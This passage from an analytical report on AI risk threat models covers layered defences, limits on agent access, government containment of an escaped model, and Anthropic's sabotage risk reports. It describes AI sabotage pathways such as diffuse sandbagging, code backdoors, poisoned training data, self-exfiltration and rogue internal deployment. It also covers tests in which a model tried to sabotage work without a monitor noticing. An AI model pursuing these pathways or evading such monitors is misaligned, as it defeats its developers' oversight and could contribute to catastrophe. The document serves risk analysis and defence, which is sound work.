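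Hiding matters most during installation and command and control, which together accounted for only about a tenth of the cost of an average attack in the study. An AI that made both stages free would save the attacker little. But an attack that defenders detect may fail, so better hiding could make attacks succeed much more often without making them much cheaper. A stage's share of the cost is therefore a poor measure of how much a defender gains by acting there, unless the analyst also estimates how often attackers fail at that stage.

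Touzet and colleagues cite the framework as an example of helpful work that does not cover the whole chain from hazard to harm. It compares stages within an attack, but it doesn't estimate how many more attacks there would be or how much damage they would do. The method would be a good way for the company in the running example to expand step 5 and find out which part of a theft is hardest for the thief, but the directors couldn't use it to decide whether to spend their money on stopping the thief or on containment.

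### Prevention, response and resilience

Most companies and governments can defend several steps in a row, so they don't have to choose just one. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sorts such defences into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or leaving survivors who can never recover.

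For a given danger, the probability of extinction is the product of three chances:

```
p = c × g × e
```

Here c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. The last two are conditional on the earlier failures, as in the chain rule.

Halving c, g or e also halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which one people can halve the most times with the same effort. Comparing reductions in percentage points would be misleading. If c is 20%, g is 10% and e is 5%, then p is one in a thousand. Reducing c by five percentage points would cut p by a quarter, and reducing g by five would cut it by half. Reducing e by five would eliminate the risk, but that would require guaranteeing that humanity survives any global catastrophe of this kind.

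The chance that a disaster gets past a layer of defence is often hardest to halve when it is close to 100%. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, people can do little to keep the damage local, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids beforehand and securing food supplies for afterwards. When every layer has a decent chance of working, the cheap improvements to each one eventually run out, and money then does more good in another layer. This is the argument for spreading money across all three layers, but it only holds if there is enough money to use up the cheap improvements. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that someone with a small budget may do best to spend it all on one layer.

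Steps 1 to 6 of the running example belong to prevention, and steps 7 and 8 to response. Resilience matters little here, because a catastrophe that killed a million people would leave almost all of humanity alive. The choice of harm also affects how valuable each layer is. Halving c and halving e reduce the risk of extinction equally, but halving c also halves the number of catastrophes that stop short of extinction, which halving e does not reduce.

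In planning a response, the paper distinguishes dangers that grow in one jump from those that grow in many steps. A jump, such as the launch of nuclear weapons, gives people few chances to act, so they have to identify the trigger in advance and guard it. A danger that spreads gradually gives them more chances, and if it grows exponentially, acting early helps far more than acting late. Copies of an escaped agent might well spread that way. If so, the company's drills would do more good by raising the first alarm sooner than by adding staff for the thirtieth day.

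Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote about extinction from any cause, but others have since applied the same idea to AI. BlueDot Impact's course *AGI Strategy* describes three layers of defence: preventing dangerous training, constraining dangerous capabilities and withstanding dangerous actions.

### Layers that fail together

Two layers that each stop 90% of threats let 1% through if they fail independently, because a tenth of the threats get past the first layer and a tenth of those get past the second. If both layers have the same flaw, the second may miss the same threats as the first, and as many as 10% could get through.

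Real layers usually fall in between. Suppose one shared flaw causes half of each layer's failures, and the rest are independent. About 5.3% of threats then get through, which is much closer to the bad case than to the good one. Adding more layers with the same flaw could never bring the figure below 5%.

A less reliable layer that fails for different reasons can therefore be the better one to add. A company whose only layer stops 90% of threats would gain nothing by adding a second 90% layer with the same weaknesses. Adding an independent layer that stops only 80% would cut the share that gets through from 10% to 2%.

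In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for weaknesses shared by seven techniques for making AI systems safe. They checked each technique against seven conditions that might make it fail, such as a sudden jump in what AI can do, or a system that pretends during training to have the aims its developers want.

Three of the techniques were easy to add to the usual way of building AI systems. One trains a system on people's ratings of its answers, another on ratings by a second AI, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system. All three were vulnerable to the same five of the seven conditions, so a company that used all three might not realise that they gave it little more protection than one would.

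AI debate and representation engineering complemented each other better. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, which could expose a system that is pretending. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a network that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Dung and Mai thought that together the two covered almost all the conditions on the list. According to their table, both fail only when a system behaves well in training and then applies what it learned in a dangerous way elsewhere. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to that condition.

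The study is a set of reasoned judgements, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. A cross in their table shows that a technique might fail under some condition, but not how likely the failure is or whether the condition will arise. They also left out safeguards that work after training, such as monitoring, which may fail for different reasons. Still, the pattern isn't surprising, because *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already called for several safety measures with unrelated weaknesses. It warned that such measures might be hard to find, since many of the problems with training on human ratings also affect other methods.

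A single cause can make several layers fail even if they are designed differently. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the one where they collided, and the congestion prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also advise against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer. The equivalent mistake in the running example would be to coordinate containment through a messaging system that the escaped agent can read.

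### A few bottlenecks or every point

The case for concentrating effort is partly mathematical. Suppose a disaster requires five events, each 90% likely, so that the disaster is 59% likely. Taking 18 percentage points off each event would lower the chance of disaster to 19%, while taking all 90 points off one event would lower it to zero. If every point took the same effort to remove, spreading the effort evenly would be the worst choice, because numbers with a given total have the largest product when they are equal.

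Concentrating effort also has practical advantages. A team responsible for one step can become good at it, and an outsider can check whether it has succeeded. Ten half-funded projects are hard to check, and the people on each may assume that another project will catch what they miss.

TsviBT's essay *Every point of intervention* (2025) makes the opposite case. It assumes that AGI will kill everyone by default and argues that people trying to prevent this should attend to every plausible point of intervention. TsviBT compares this with a full-court press in basketball, in which a team challenges its opponents all over the court instead of waiting near its own basket. The press is tiring and leaves fewer players near the basket, but it gives the opponents many more chances to lose the ball.

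TsviBT also uses five events with a 90% chance each, but assumes that some percentage points are harder to remove than others. Each event can usually happen in several ways, as when any of several funders could pay for a research group, and some of those ways are much easier to prevent than others. Getting an event from 90% down to 72% might be easy, while getting it from 72% to zero might be impossible. In that case the sensible plan is to make the easy reductions for all five events, which lowers the chance of disaster to 19%.

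So the dispute is largely about how fast returns diminish, which can differ from one step to the next. Blocking an agent's outside connections might be nearly all or nothing, since a single open channel could be enough for an escape. That favours finishing the job before starting another. With public and political support for restrictions on AI, small gains are probably useful on their own. TsviBT describes someone who was trying, more or less alone, to get the French government to take the risk seriously. This person doubted it would matter, because most people in policy think only the United States and China count, but TsviBT thought the effort was quite valuable.

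The essay is most persuasive about correlation. If nobody can convince major countries to ban AGI research, it is probably also harder to convince researchers to stop. TsviBT treats this as a clue to a common cause, whereas an analyst would normally treat it as bad news about two layers failing together. Perhaps the same funder pays for both the research and the lobbying against a ban, or perhaps the danger doesn't feel real to governments or researchers. Acting on the common cause could help in both places. In the running example, the common cause is weak security, which has no box of its own in the diagram.

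TsviBT admits this outlook doesn't help much with setting priorities, and says that many plans do harm and that attending to every point doesn't mean taking every possible action. TsviBT also expects each person or organisation to specialise in one or two points, and warns that specialists tend to overrate the points they work on.

That concession makes the two positions easier to reconcile. A company with a limited budget should concentrate, for the reasons Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give. A large funder or a government, by contrast, can see which steps nobody is working on, and the first million dollars spent on a neglected step may achieve more than the hundredth million spent on a popular one. It should still find out why a step is neglected before funding work on it, because for some steps the reason is that nobody has found anything useful to do.

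### When the threat adapts

So far the calculations have mostly assumed that the danger doesn't react to what defenders do. That is true of asteroids, but thieves react to defences, and an AI system with a harmful aim might too.

Suppose a thief has one attempt to steal the model and can either break into the network, with a 10% chance of success, or bribe an employee, with a 9% chance. The thief will choose the break-in. If the company makes a break-in impossible, the thief will turn to bribery, and the risk will fall only from 10% to 9%. The company's analysts might still report that they have eliminated the risk, because they have blocked the only method the thief was planning to use.

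This is a serious problem for concentrating effort when there are other ways to reach the same step. Hardening nine ways in achieves nothing against a thief who knows about the tenth and can use it just as well. The company has to cover all the alternatives or act at a step they all lead to. Containment is attractive because it acts at such a step, but that would also make it the obvious thing for an escaped agent to defeat, perhaps by spreading widely before anyone raises the alarm.

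Independent layers of defence let only 1% through when they fail by chance, but a capable agent can look for a flaw they share or defeat them one at a time. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), an essay in favour of stacking many techniques, concedes that a sufficiently powerful AI might break them all at once. It replies that the AI wouldn't know exactly which defences its developers had put in place.

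That reply depends on how the company works. An agent with broad access might read documents describing its own monitoring, and it may have learned about common techniques from published research. To keep the advantage, the company would have to hide some of its defences from its agents and change them from time to time. Even then, the advantage may not last through repeated attempts, because an agent that can share information with other copies of itself could learn from every failure.

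Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point to a similar difficulty at the last layer. An attacker who wants to kill everyone can anticipate where survivors might hide, so a shelter that would protect people from a natural pandemic may not protect them from a deliberate attack.

Analysts therefore need to estimate the risk that remains after the opponent responds. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to change their methods as AI makes some stages easier, so they plan to keep updating their collection of attacks. This works for ordinary cybercrime because attackers leave plenty of evidence. There may be no such evidence for an agent that escapes, so the company would have to create it. It could give a team of testers a full description of its defences and ask them to get a harmless file out by any route they like. Their success rate after several attempts could then replace the analysts' first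 guess for step 4.

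## From a chosen arrow to a concrete action

Suppose the company's directors decide to work on step 3, the agent's broad access. If the minutes record only "restrict agents' access", nothing may change, because somebody still has to turn the decision into specific work. The infrastructure team might assume that the security team will do it, and each manager might believe that their own agents already have as little access as possible.

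### What an action must specify

BlueDot Impact has tried to write a plan for the whole field of AI safety. Its *What makes a good AI safety plan* defines a plan as a set of proposed actions that answers "who does what, when, how and why?" The "why" includes the actor's own motives, because a plan that relies on companies acting against their interests will probably fail unless somebody can compel them.

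For a step in a threat model, a complete action specifies:

- who acts, by name or job title
- what they do, in enough detail for a colleague to take over
- when they must finish
- what authority they have, including whose objections they can overrule
- what result would show that the action worked
- what result would show that it had failed, and what happens then

Success and failure need separate entries because many results show neither. If no agent escapes this year, the new limits may have worked, or no agent may have tried. Defining failure in advance also helps, because people who have spent a year on a project can usually find a reason to call it a partial success.

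"No agent with a harmful aim gets broad access" is a goal, because it describes an outcome the company wants. "Agents should have no more access than they need" is a principle, which managers can apply to any request. Only an action, such as "The head of infrastructure closes every unused agent account by 1 March", gives someone a task, though people still need the goal to understand why the accounts matter.

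Published proposals often mix the three. *What AI companies should do*, a list of recommended actions, admits that some of them amount to doing good things in some area "without pinning down what to do". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for work to "build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities", which remains a goal until someone decides which agency would halt which activities. Companies' own policies have the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined 12 of them and found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them.

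Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is easier to check. In an entry dated 2 April 2026, Anthropic reports that it has completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. This task has a clear end, but finishing it doesn't show that the safeguards improved. Anthropic would need another measure for that. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also objects that the roadmap contains "public goals" and no commitments. Anthropic could therefore miss a goal without breaking a promise.

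### Limiting an agent's access

Here is step 3 as an action for the invented company. The deadlines and thresholds are illustrative.

| Part of the action | What the directors write down |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The head of infrastructure |
| What they do | Replace agents' permanent accounts on the main systems with temporary ones. Each account covers one named task and closes when the task ends, or after eight hours. Access to the stored model or the security settings requires approval from the task's manager and from a security officer outside the manager's team |
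| By when | Within three months for the computers that hold the model, and six months for the other main systems |
| Authority | The security officer can refuse any request, and only the board can overrule a refusal, in writing |
| Sign that it worked | Each quarter, testers make 50 requests that staff ought to refuse, and staff refuse them all. Weekly scans find no agent account without a current task |
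| Sign that it failed | Staff grant a forbidden request, a scan finds a stray account, or the board overrules more than two refusals in a quarter. The security officer then suspends agents' access to the affected system until the head of infrastructure has fixed the cause |

The limit on overruling exists because exceptions are the most likely way for the rule to weaken over time. Each exception may seem reasonable to a board with a product to release.

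If the new rules cut the chance of step 3 from 80% to 20%, the chance of route one falls from 3.2% to 0.8%, and the chance of a million deaths falls from about 0.40% to 0.29%. The quarterly tests can only partly support such an estimate, because staff who wrongly granted 5% of forbidden requests would still refuse all 50 test requests about 8% of the time.

The main drawback is that the agents become less useful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which a narrow scope makes an agent easier to control but much less general-purpose. The company can reduce this drawback by matching the strictness of the rules to the stakes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse and, for high-stakes work, permissions that adapt to the risk, with continuous checks and automatic revocation.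 Under the rules in the table, agents could keep permanent accounts on a test server that holds nothing sensitive.

The directors shouldn't assume their teams already do this. Of the 35 developers in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), nine reported controlling which data and tools their agents could reach, and seven had built in a step where users confirm, approve or revise the agent's actions.

### Deciding which access an agent needs

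A manager who wants to grant only the necessary access has to know what is necessary. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, propose a framework for making that judgement. They would ideally set limits according to what an AI system can do and tends to do. But researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control, which smaller skills make them up, and how strong they would have to be. The framework therefore concentrates on three things that the people deploying a system can decide today:

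- Deployment context: the system's job and the setting where it does it
- Affordances: the resources through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection
- Permissions: what it may do with those resources

To post on social media, for example, an AI system needs both access to the site and permission to publish. It might be able to open the site and read posts but not be allowed to publish any.

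The deployer first assesses whether the context is high-stakes, meaning that a malfunction could do severe damage and spread through connected systems before people could respond. Scanning a military archive is safer than helping to aim weapons, though the military runs both systems. Stix and colleagues also count critical infrastructure and AI research as high-stakes, so an agent at the invented company would need strict limits. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

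Next, the deployer checks whether the task requires each affordance and permission, what else it would let the system do, and whether the system could talk someone into granting more. Stix and colleagues apply this to an assistant that summarises and answers a person's email. They remove its internet access, which it doesn't need for replying, and its permission to delete messages, since archiving them is enough. The assistant could also attach any file on the computer to an email, so they suggest restricting it to one folder that only the user can fill, or having the user approve each email. For appointments, a calendar that shows only busy and free times would do.

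The evidence for the framework is mostly indirect. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost. Critical infrastructure and the military each appeared in two of the 12. AI research is on the high-stakes list because companies and researchers are paying more attention to its dangers. The review can't show how much harm the restrictions would prevent. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) provides some experimental support, as agents' violations rose from 0% to 55% when constraints were weakened and an unsafe action was also available.

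The framework also depends more on knowing the system's capabilities than it first appears to. Its checklist has the deployer consider what each permission would unlock "given the AI system capabilities", and whether the system is capable of manipulating its users. A deployer who can't answer those questions will have to guess how tight the limits should be.

Stix and colleagues expect the restrictions to become harder to maintain, because more capable systems will be more profitable with wide access and may eventually persuade people to grant it or find ways round the restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that deployers may face pressure to cut back on such safeguards when they are costly or slow to develop. These pressures are a good reason to give somebody outside the product team the power to refuse.

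### Working back from wrong answers

Even a careful manager may not foresee what an agent would do with a permission. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) suggests learning this from the system's own mistakes, in order to decide which affordances and permissions to restrict first. Pistillo also worked on the Apollo framework.

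The deployer starts by giving the system a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, that resembles its real job. For each wrong answer, the deployer then lists the affordances and permissions that the system would need to act on it. Finally, the deployer restricts those that a wrong answer requires and the right answer doesn't:

```
restrict = (needed for any wrong answer) − (needed for the right answer)
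```

In the paper's example, an intelligence agency uses an AI system to help classify documents. An analyst with clearance for secret material wants a summary of 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing. Some lines have no classification mark. The system could mark all of them top secret without telling the analyst, mark them all unclassified, or leave them unmarked and include them in the summary. It should instead propose marks for a human to review and leave those lines out of the summary in the meantime.

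Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that the three wrong answers might require, and remove two of them. The system may no longer add its proposed marks to the notes or summarise unmarked lines. These restrictions block all three mistakes but still allow the right answer, because the system can propose marks separately and summarise everything else the analyst has clearance to read.

The example is only an illustration. Pistillo and colleagues wrote the question and its wrong answers themselves, and did not report testing any AI system on it. They also assumed that the agency could enforce the restrictions, and acknowledged that benchmarks can be biased, unrealistic or incomplete.

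In a larger benchmark, a permission that leads to a mistake on one question may be necessary for the right answer to another. With hundreds of questions, there may be few permissions the deployer could remove without losing a right answer. The deployer would then have to attach conditions to the rest, such as allowing summaries of unmarked lines only after a human has reviewed them.

The method also works much better for honest mistakes than for a harmful aim. An agent that recognises a test, as it might in step 2, can give the right answers, leaving the deployer with no wrong ones to work back from. The company could still use the method to catch an agent that would carelessly copy the model to an outside server while repairing a backup, but a good score isn't a reason to relax other limits.

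### Containment as a government's job

By step 7, copies may be running on computers that belong to many different firms. The company can't order those firms to do anything, so the main actor has to be a government. The goal of being able to halt dangerous AI activities might become this action:

| Part of the action | What the government writes down |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The director of the national cybersecurity agency |
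| What they do | Open a duty desk that takes alarms from AI developers at any hour and orders computing companies to switch off machines running an escaped model. Companies have four hours to comply |
| By when | The desk opens within six months of the law that authorises it, and runs its first drill three months later |
| Authority | The law allows emergency orders that last 72 hours, which a judge can extend. It protects companies that comply from lawsuits by the customers they cut off |
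| Sign that it worked | Twice a year, an outside team hides 40 harmless programs on machines rented from different companies. The desk finds them all and has them switched off within seven days |
| Sign that it failed | A program is still running after seven days, or a company misses the four-hour limit. The director reports the cause to the legislature within 30 days, with a date for the next drill |

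The seven-day target leaves a margin within the running example's thirty days, because a real AI would probably try to hide. A drill can show whether the desk knows whom to call and whether companies obey, but not how they would cope with a program that resists. The agency also needs to find out beforehand which machines support hospitals and other essential services, or its order could itself do serious damage.

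Drafting the law is a separate action that has to come first, because the director has no power to issue orders until the legislature passes it. The draft must say whom it binds precisely enough for a company to work out whether it is covered. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, does this. Its duties would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

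But that definition would miss some of the most important actors in step 7, because a firm that rents computers to the thief may never have trained a model. The emergency law would need its own test, such as how many AI chips a firm rents out. The law also wouldn't cover computers abroad, so the foreign ministry would need to work in parallel on agreements with the countries that host most of them. Without those agreements, the desk could pass every domestic drill and still fail to contain a real escape.

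### BlueDot Impact's attempt to cover the field

Describing actions for two steps took two tables. In December 2024, BlueDot Impact considered several ways to build a plan for AI safety as a whole, including a "bottom-up" analysis that would start with individual risks and work towards interventions. It rated this approach high for being easy to start but low for avoiding endless work.

The rating was accurate. In its later account of the exercise, BlueDot Impact says the team started with the MIT AI Risk Repository but found it unsuitable. After reviewing more than 30 resources, the team chose BlueDot's own article on AI risks. For each risk, they defined the harm, imagined scenarios under different conditions, split each scenario into a causal chain, and looked for interventions at every step. They then planned to find the smallest set of interventions that covered all the major risks.

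About five risks broke down into about 25 scenarios and 125 steps, with potentially thousands of interventions. With only ten interventions per step, there would be 1,250, and spending 15 minutes on each would take more than 300 hours, not counting the time to compare them.

BlueDot therefore had Claude do much of the first pass, using four prompts. One was for summarising a risk and listing its concrete harms, including who would suffer them. Another was for producing scenarios with different actors and circumstances. A third was for dividing a scenario into steps, proposing interventions for each step and marking anything uncertain. The last was for entering the results in a database, reusing existing interventions where possible and checking that none were missing. Each entry recorded the key actors, timing and difficulty.

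The model did an acceptable first pass with enough guidance, but BlueDot struggled to get good interventions from it. The prompt asked for practical actions instead of general principles, but its sample answer included giving people a sense of purpose and community so that fewer become radicalised, a task that is hard to assign to anyone.

BlueDot at first left out the stage of defining the harms, but found that including it made a surprisingly large difference because it clarified for both the people and the model what the scenarios were about. The results leaned heavily towards small fixes, which together often resembled a strategy of "muddle through doing generally good things". The procedure probably encourages this. If an analyst asks 125 times what would block a particular step, most answers will be measures that block only that step. Slowing down the whole industry might help with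 60 of the steps without being the obvious answer for any of them.

Combining the interventions into a strategy was extremely difficult. Many conflicted, worked on different timescales or needed incompatible institutions, and the analysis didn't make clear which to prioritise. BlueDot later tried organising its plan around milestones instead. Its account is an informal report of one team's experience, so another team might do better. A newer language model might also generate better interventions, but somebody would still have to choose between the ones that conflict.

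### Combining interventions

Merging duplicates is the easiest part of the job. "Limit agents' accounts", "apply least privilege" and "review agents' access" are probably the same action. But two entries called "monitor the network" are different actions if the company carries out one and a computing firm carries out the other. Merging too freely also favours vague entries. An entry as broad as "improve cybersecurity" would connect to dozens of steps and look like the best intervention in the database, although it is too vague to act on.

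The next task is to find a small set of actions that covers many pathways. Like a minimal path set, it doesn't have to cover every step. In the running example, the company could limit how much data anyone can send out of the computers that hold the model. The escaping agent, the thief and the persuaded employee all have to move the same very large files, so one limit would hinder all three. The limit wouldn't stop someone who carried the files out on a storage drive.

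Choosing the action with the widest coverage first, then the one that adds most to it, is quick but can give a poor result. Suppose there are six pathways and three possible actions:

| Action | Pathways it blocks |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 5 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 |

An analyst who starts with A will still need both B and C, which would have been enough without A. When the list is short, a computer can check every combination.

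The smallest set also has no backup actions. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* criticises plans in which every step depends on a condition being true, and lists eight such conditions for Google's safety plan of April 2025. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. An analyst can guard against this by covering each serious pathway with at least two actions that rely on different assumptions. In the example with six pathways, that would mean keeping A after all, as a backup for pathways 1 to 4, and finding further actions for pathways 5 and 6.

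Conflicts are harder to handle. One of BlueDot's examples is restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while also trying to spread access to AI. Restrictions keep capable models away from some malicious groups, but they leave more power with a few companies and governments. If the invented company published its model, it would have less control over the technology, but the thief could download a copy instead of stealing one.

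An analyst can mark this conflict and record which pathways each choice makes more likely, though a diagram can't settle it. Whoever must decide then has a narrower question, such as whether the company could publish older models that have passed certain tests and keep the newest ones private. Checking for conflicts takes time, since even 100 distinct actions make 4,950 pairs, so it makes sense to begin with pairs that involve the same actor, budget or model.

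The remaining actions have to be put in order. Some depend on others, as the duty desk depends on the law, and some are useful mainly because they are quick. If the emergency law takes a year to pass, the desk would open after 18 months and hold its first drill after 21, but within three months the company could restrict access to the computers that hold the model. If the company plans to deploy a more capable agent in nine months, containment will be no better by then than it is now. The directors would have to decide how much access to give that agent, assuming that nobody will have practised shutting down an escaped agent.

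## What developers' risk reports and real incidents show

The company and agent in the diagram are invented, so the diagram has never been tested against real events. But real AI developers have started to publish threat models of their own systems, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed ones. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations while the agents' developers were testing them, so we can now compare published pathways with events.

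### From a pilot to a regular duty

Anthropic began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. It examines whether one of the company's models, Claude Opus 4, might commit sabotage, Anthropic's term for acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the risk as they found it, rather than arguing that it was below a limit chosen in advance.

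Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, then made risk reports routine by requiring one every three to six months. Each report must cover all the models Anthropic has released, plus any internal model that could add significant risk, such as one that does large-scale research autonomously.

Anthropic's rating of the danger from misaligned models has risen over four assessments:

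| Date | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

These words don't correspond to fixed numbers. In the pilot, Anthropic wrote that it did not understand the pathways well enough to reach a consensus on a precise probability. So readers can't tell whether "low" is more or less than the 0.4% in the running example, or whether another company's "low" means the same thing.

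Anthropic raised its risk rating in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that he would lean towards "medium". He also points out that the threat model doesn't deal directly with cyberattacks. So Anthropic changed its conclusion because of events that its pathways had not covered very well.

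### The eight pathways

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists eight pathways to sabotage, and the August report kept the same list:

| Pathway | What the AI system would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Diffuse sandbagging | Do safety research slightly worse than it could, across many tasks |
| 2. Targeted sabotage of safety research | Spoil particular pieces of research |
| 3. Code backdoors | Leave hidden weaknesses that a later misaligned model could use |
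| 4. Poisoned training data | Pass its misalignment on to later models |
| 5. Self-exfiltration | Get a copy of itself out of the company and operate independently |
| 6. Rogue internal deployment | Keep running inside the company without permission |
| 7. Sabotage at other AI developers | Undermine research at other companies that use it |
| 8. Sabotage in governments | Manipulate the decisions of major governments |

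Each of these pathways ends when the AI system has made a later catastrophe more likely, before any deaths occur. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that would raise the likelihood by at least half, for example by raising the chance of a global catastrophe from 2% to 3%. Stopping there means the company doesn't have to describe the catastrophe, but it also leaves out everyone who might still prevent it. In the running example, this would be like ending the diagram before step 7, when computing companies and governments try to contain the AI.

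Self-exfiltration corresponds to route one of the running example. Rogue internal deployment has no counterpart there, because step 4 requires a copy on computers that the company can't switch off. An agent hidden on the company's own machines never reaches that step, although it might do just as much damage. The invented company should probably add rogue internal deployment as another route.

The comparison also shows a possible gap in Anthropic's list. None of the eight pathways covers a thief who steals a model and then loses control of it, because the pilot excluded threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central role. The February report discusses model theft under chemical and biological weapons, where the worry is deliberate misuse by the thief. Route two of the running example falls between these categories, as one would expect from Ngo's objection to separating misuse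 from misalignment.

Some of the conditions for sabotage depend on how the company works. Anthropic considered serious sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. If models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, it considered sabotage highly plausible, depending on their goals and how closely anyone monitored them. By August, thezvi had inferred from Anthropic's account of its safeguards that people no longer did most internal code reviews. If he is right, the company has moved somewhat closer to the more dangerous case by changing its own procedures.

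### How the August report divides the expected harm

The February report argued mainly from what Opus 4.6 could do and how it behaved. The August report set out a more formal calculation of the catastrophic harm that Anthropic should expect from its models' misalignment, after allowing for safeguards. It divides this harm into parts that add up to the total:

```
total harm   = harm through the eight pathways
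             + harm through any other pathway
             + harm from misalignment that someone caused on purpose

harm through = known misalignment
the eight      + unknown misalignment across many situations
pathways       + unknown misalignment in particular situations
```

The first two lines of the total concern misalignment that arises by accident. For each kind of misalignment within the eight pathways, Anthropic multiplies the chance that it exists, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm which safeguards would fail to stop. The company then rates these factors in words:

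| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, across many situations | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, in particular situations | Low, combined with the harm | Low, combined with the chance | Low |

The division is useful because it shows what a critic has to dispute. Anthropic accepts, for example, that Claude is sometimes misaligned, so the argument is about whether the known kinds of misalignment could lead to a catastrophe and whether there are worse kinds that nobody has found.

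However, the rating for unknown misalignment across many situations is hard to defend. If such misalignment exists, Anthropic's tests have already missed it, so thezvi thinks other safeguards are unlikely to catch it. The same problem arises when the escape rate of ordinary agents is used to estimate the escape rate of an agent with a harmful aim. A monitoring system that catches 90% of ordinary misbehaviour might catch only 30% of misbehaviour that has passed every earlier test. Anthropic claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work here, and relies mostly on this kind of misalignment being very improbable.

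Many of the ratings also depend on a single claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. By this, Anthropic means the ability to deliberately undermine the checks it uses to evaluate and restrain them. Staff have seen no sign of a dangerous aim, which is good evidence that there isn't one if the claim is true, but much weaker evidence if it is false. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would also fail if this one did. A mistake about covert capabilities could therefore weaken the case against most of the eight pathways at once.

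Anthropic has no measurements of harm through any other pathway. It argues that this harm is low because it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and found only these pathways. The psychologists' experiment with the car that wouldn't start is a reason to be cautious about such arguments, since even experienced mechanics failed to notice how much was missing from the list of possible causes.

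thezvi makes a further objection, which is that the company has spent a long time preparing for these particular eight pathways. Its success in dealing with them says little about how it would cope with one it hadn't prepared for, just as a student who has seen the exam questions may do badly on a different paper. The list would be better evidence if somebody had kept part of it from the people who designed the safeguards.

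Anthropic also rates the risk of harm from deliberate misalignment as low, because inserting a dangerous hidden tendency without anyone noticing would be difficult and few people would want a catastrophe. But thezvi points out that someone might tamper with a model for a limited purpose, such as fraud, and cause a catastrophe by accident.

### Following sandbagging from claim to safeguard

Diffuse sandbagging is a good pathway to examine because it has no single event that could set off an alarm. Suppose an AI system does thousands of small research tasks on making its successors safe, and does each one slightly worse than it could. The developer learns less than it should, and may release the next model without knowing what is wrong with it.

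In the pilot, Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks. To test this claim for research, the team prompted the model to do worse on purpose at machine-learning tasks while a weaker AI system monitored it for sabotage. Opus 4 was about as good at sabotaging its work undetected as an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its work was generally either sabotaged so obviously that the monitor would catch it often enough, or still adequate as research.

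In a second test, the model had to complete a harmless task and a secret harmful one without getting caught. When Opus 4 reasoned at length before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the harmful task in its reasoning, which made it easy to catch.

These results support the claim, but Anthropic identified two weaknesses in them. The team wasn't confident that it had drawn out the model's best sabotage, and thought that better prompts might have improved the sabotage noticeably. Anthropic's training had also probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, which would make a monitor that reads the reasoning less useful. Anthropic said it had moved away from this kind of training in newer models, but thezvi lists, among the problems that the company disclosed in August, that models' reasoning was exposed to grading.

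The safeguards against sandbagging mostly aim to detect it. Staff may notice odd results when they use the model, and automated systems check records of the model's coding work and the changes it proposes. In August, Anthropic argued that sandbagging was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that staff might well catch it. But it accepted that this pathway is inherently hard to detect, and left it out of its main argument that monitoring would stop reversible harm.

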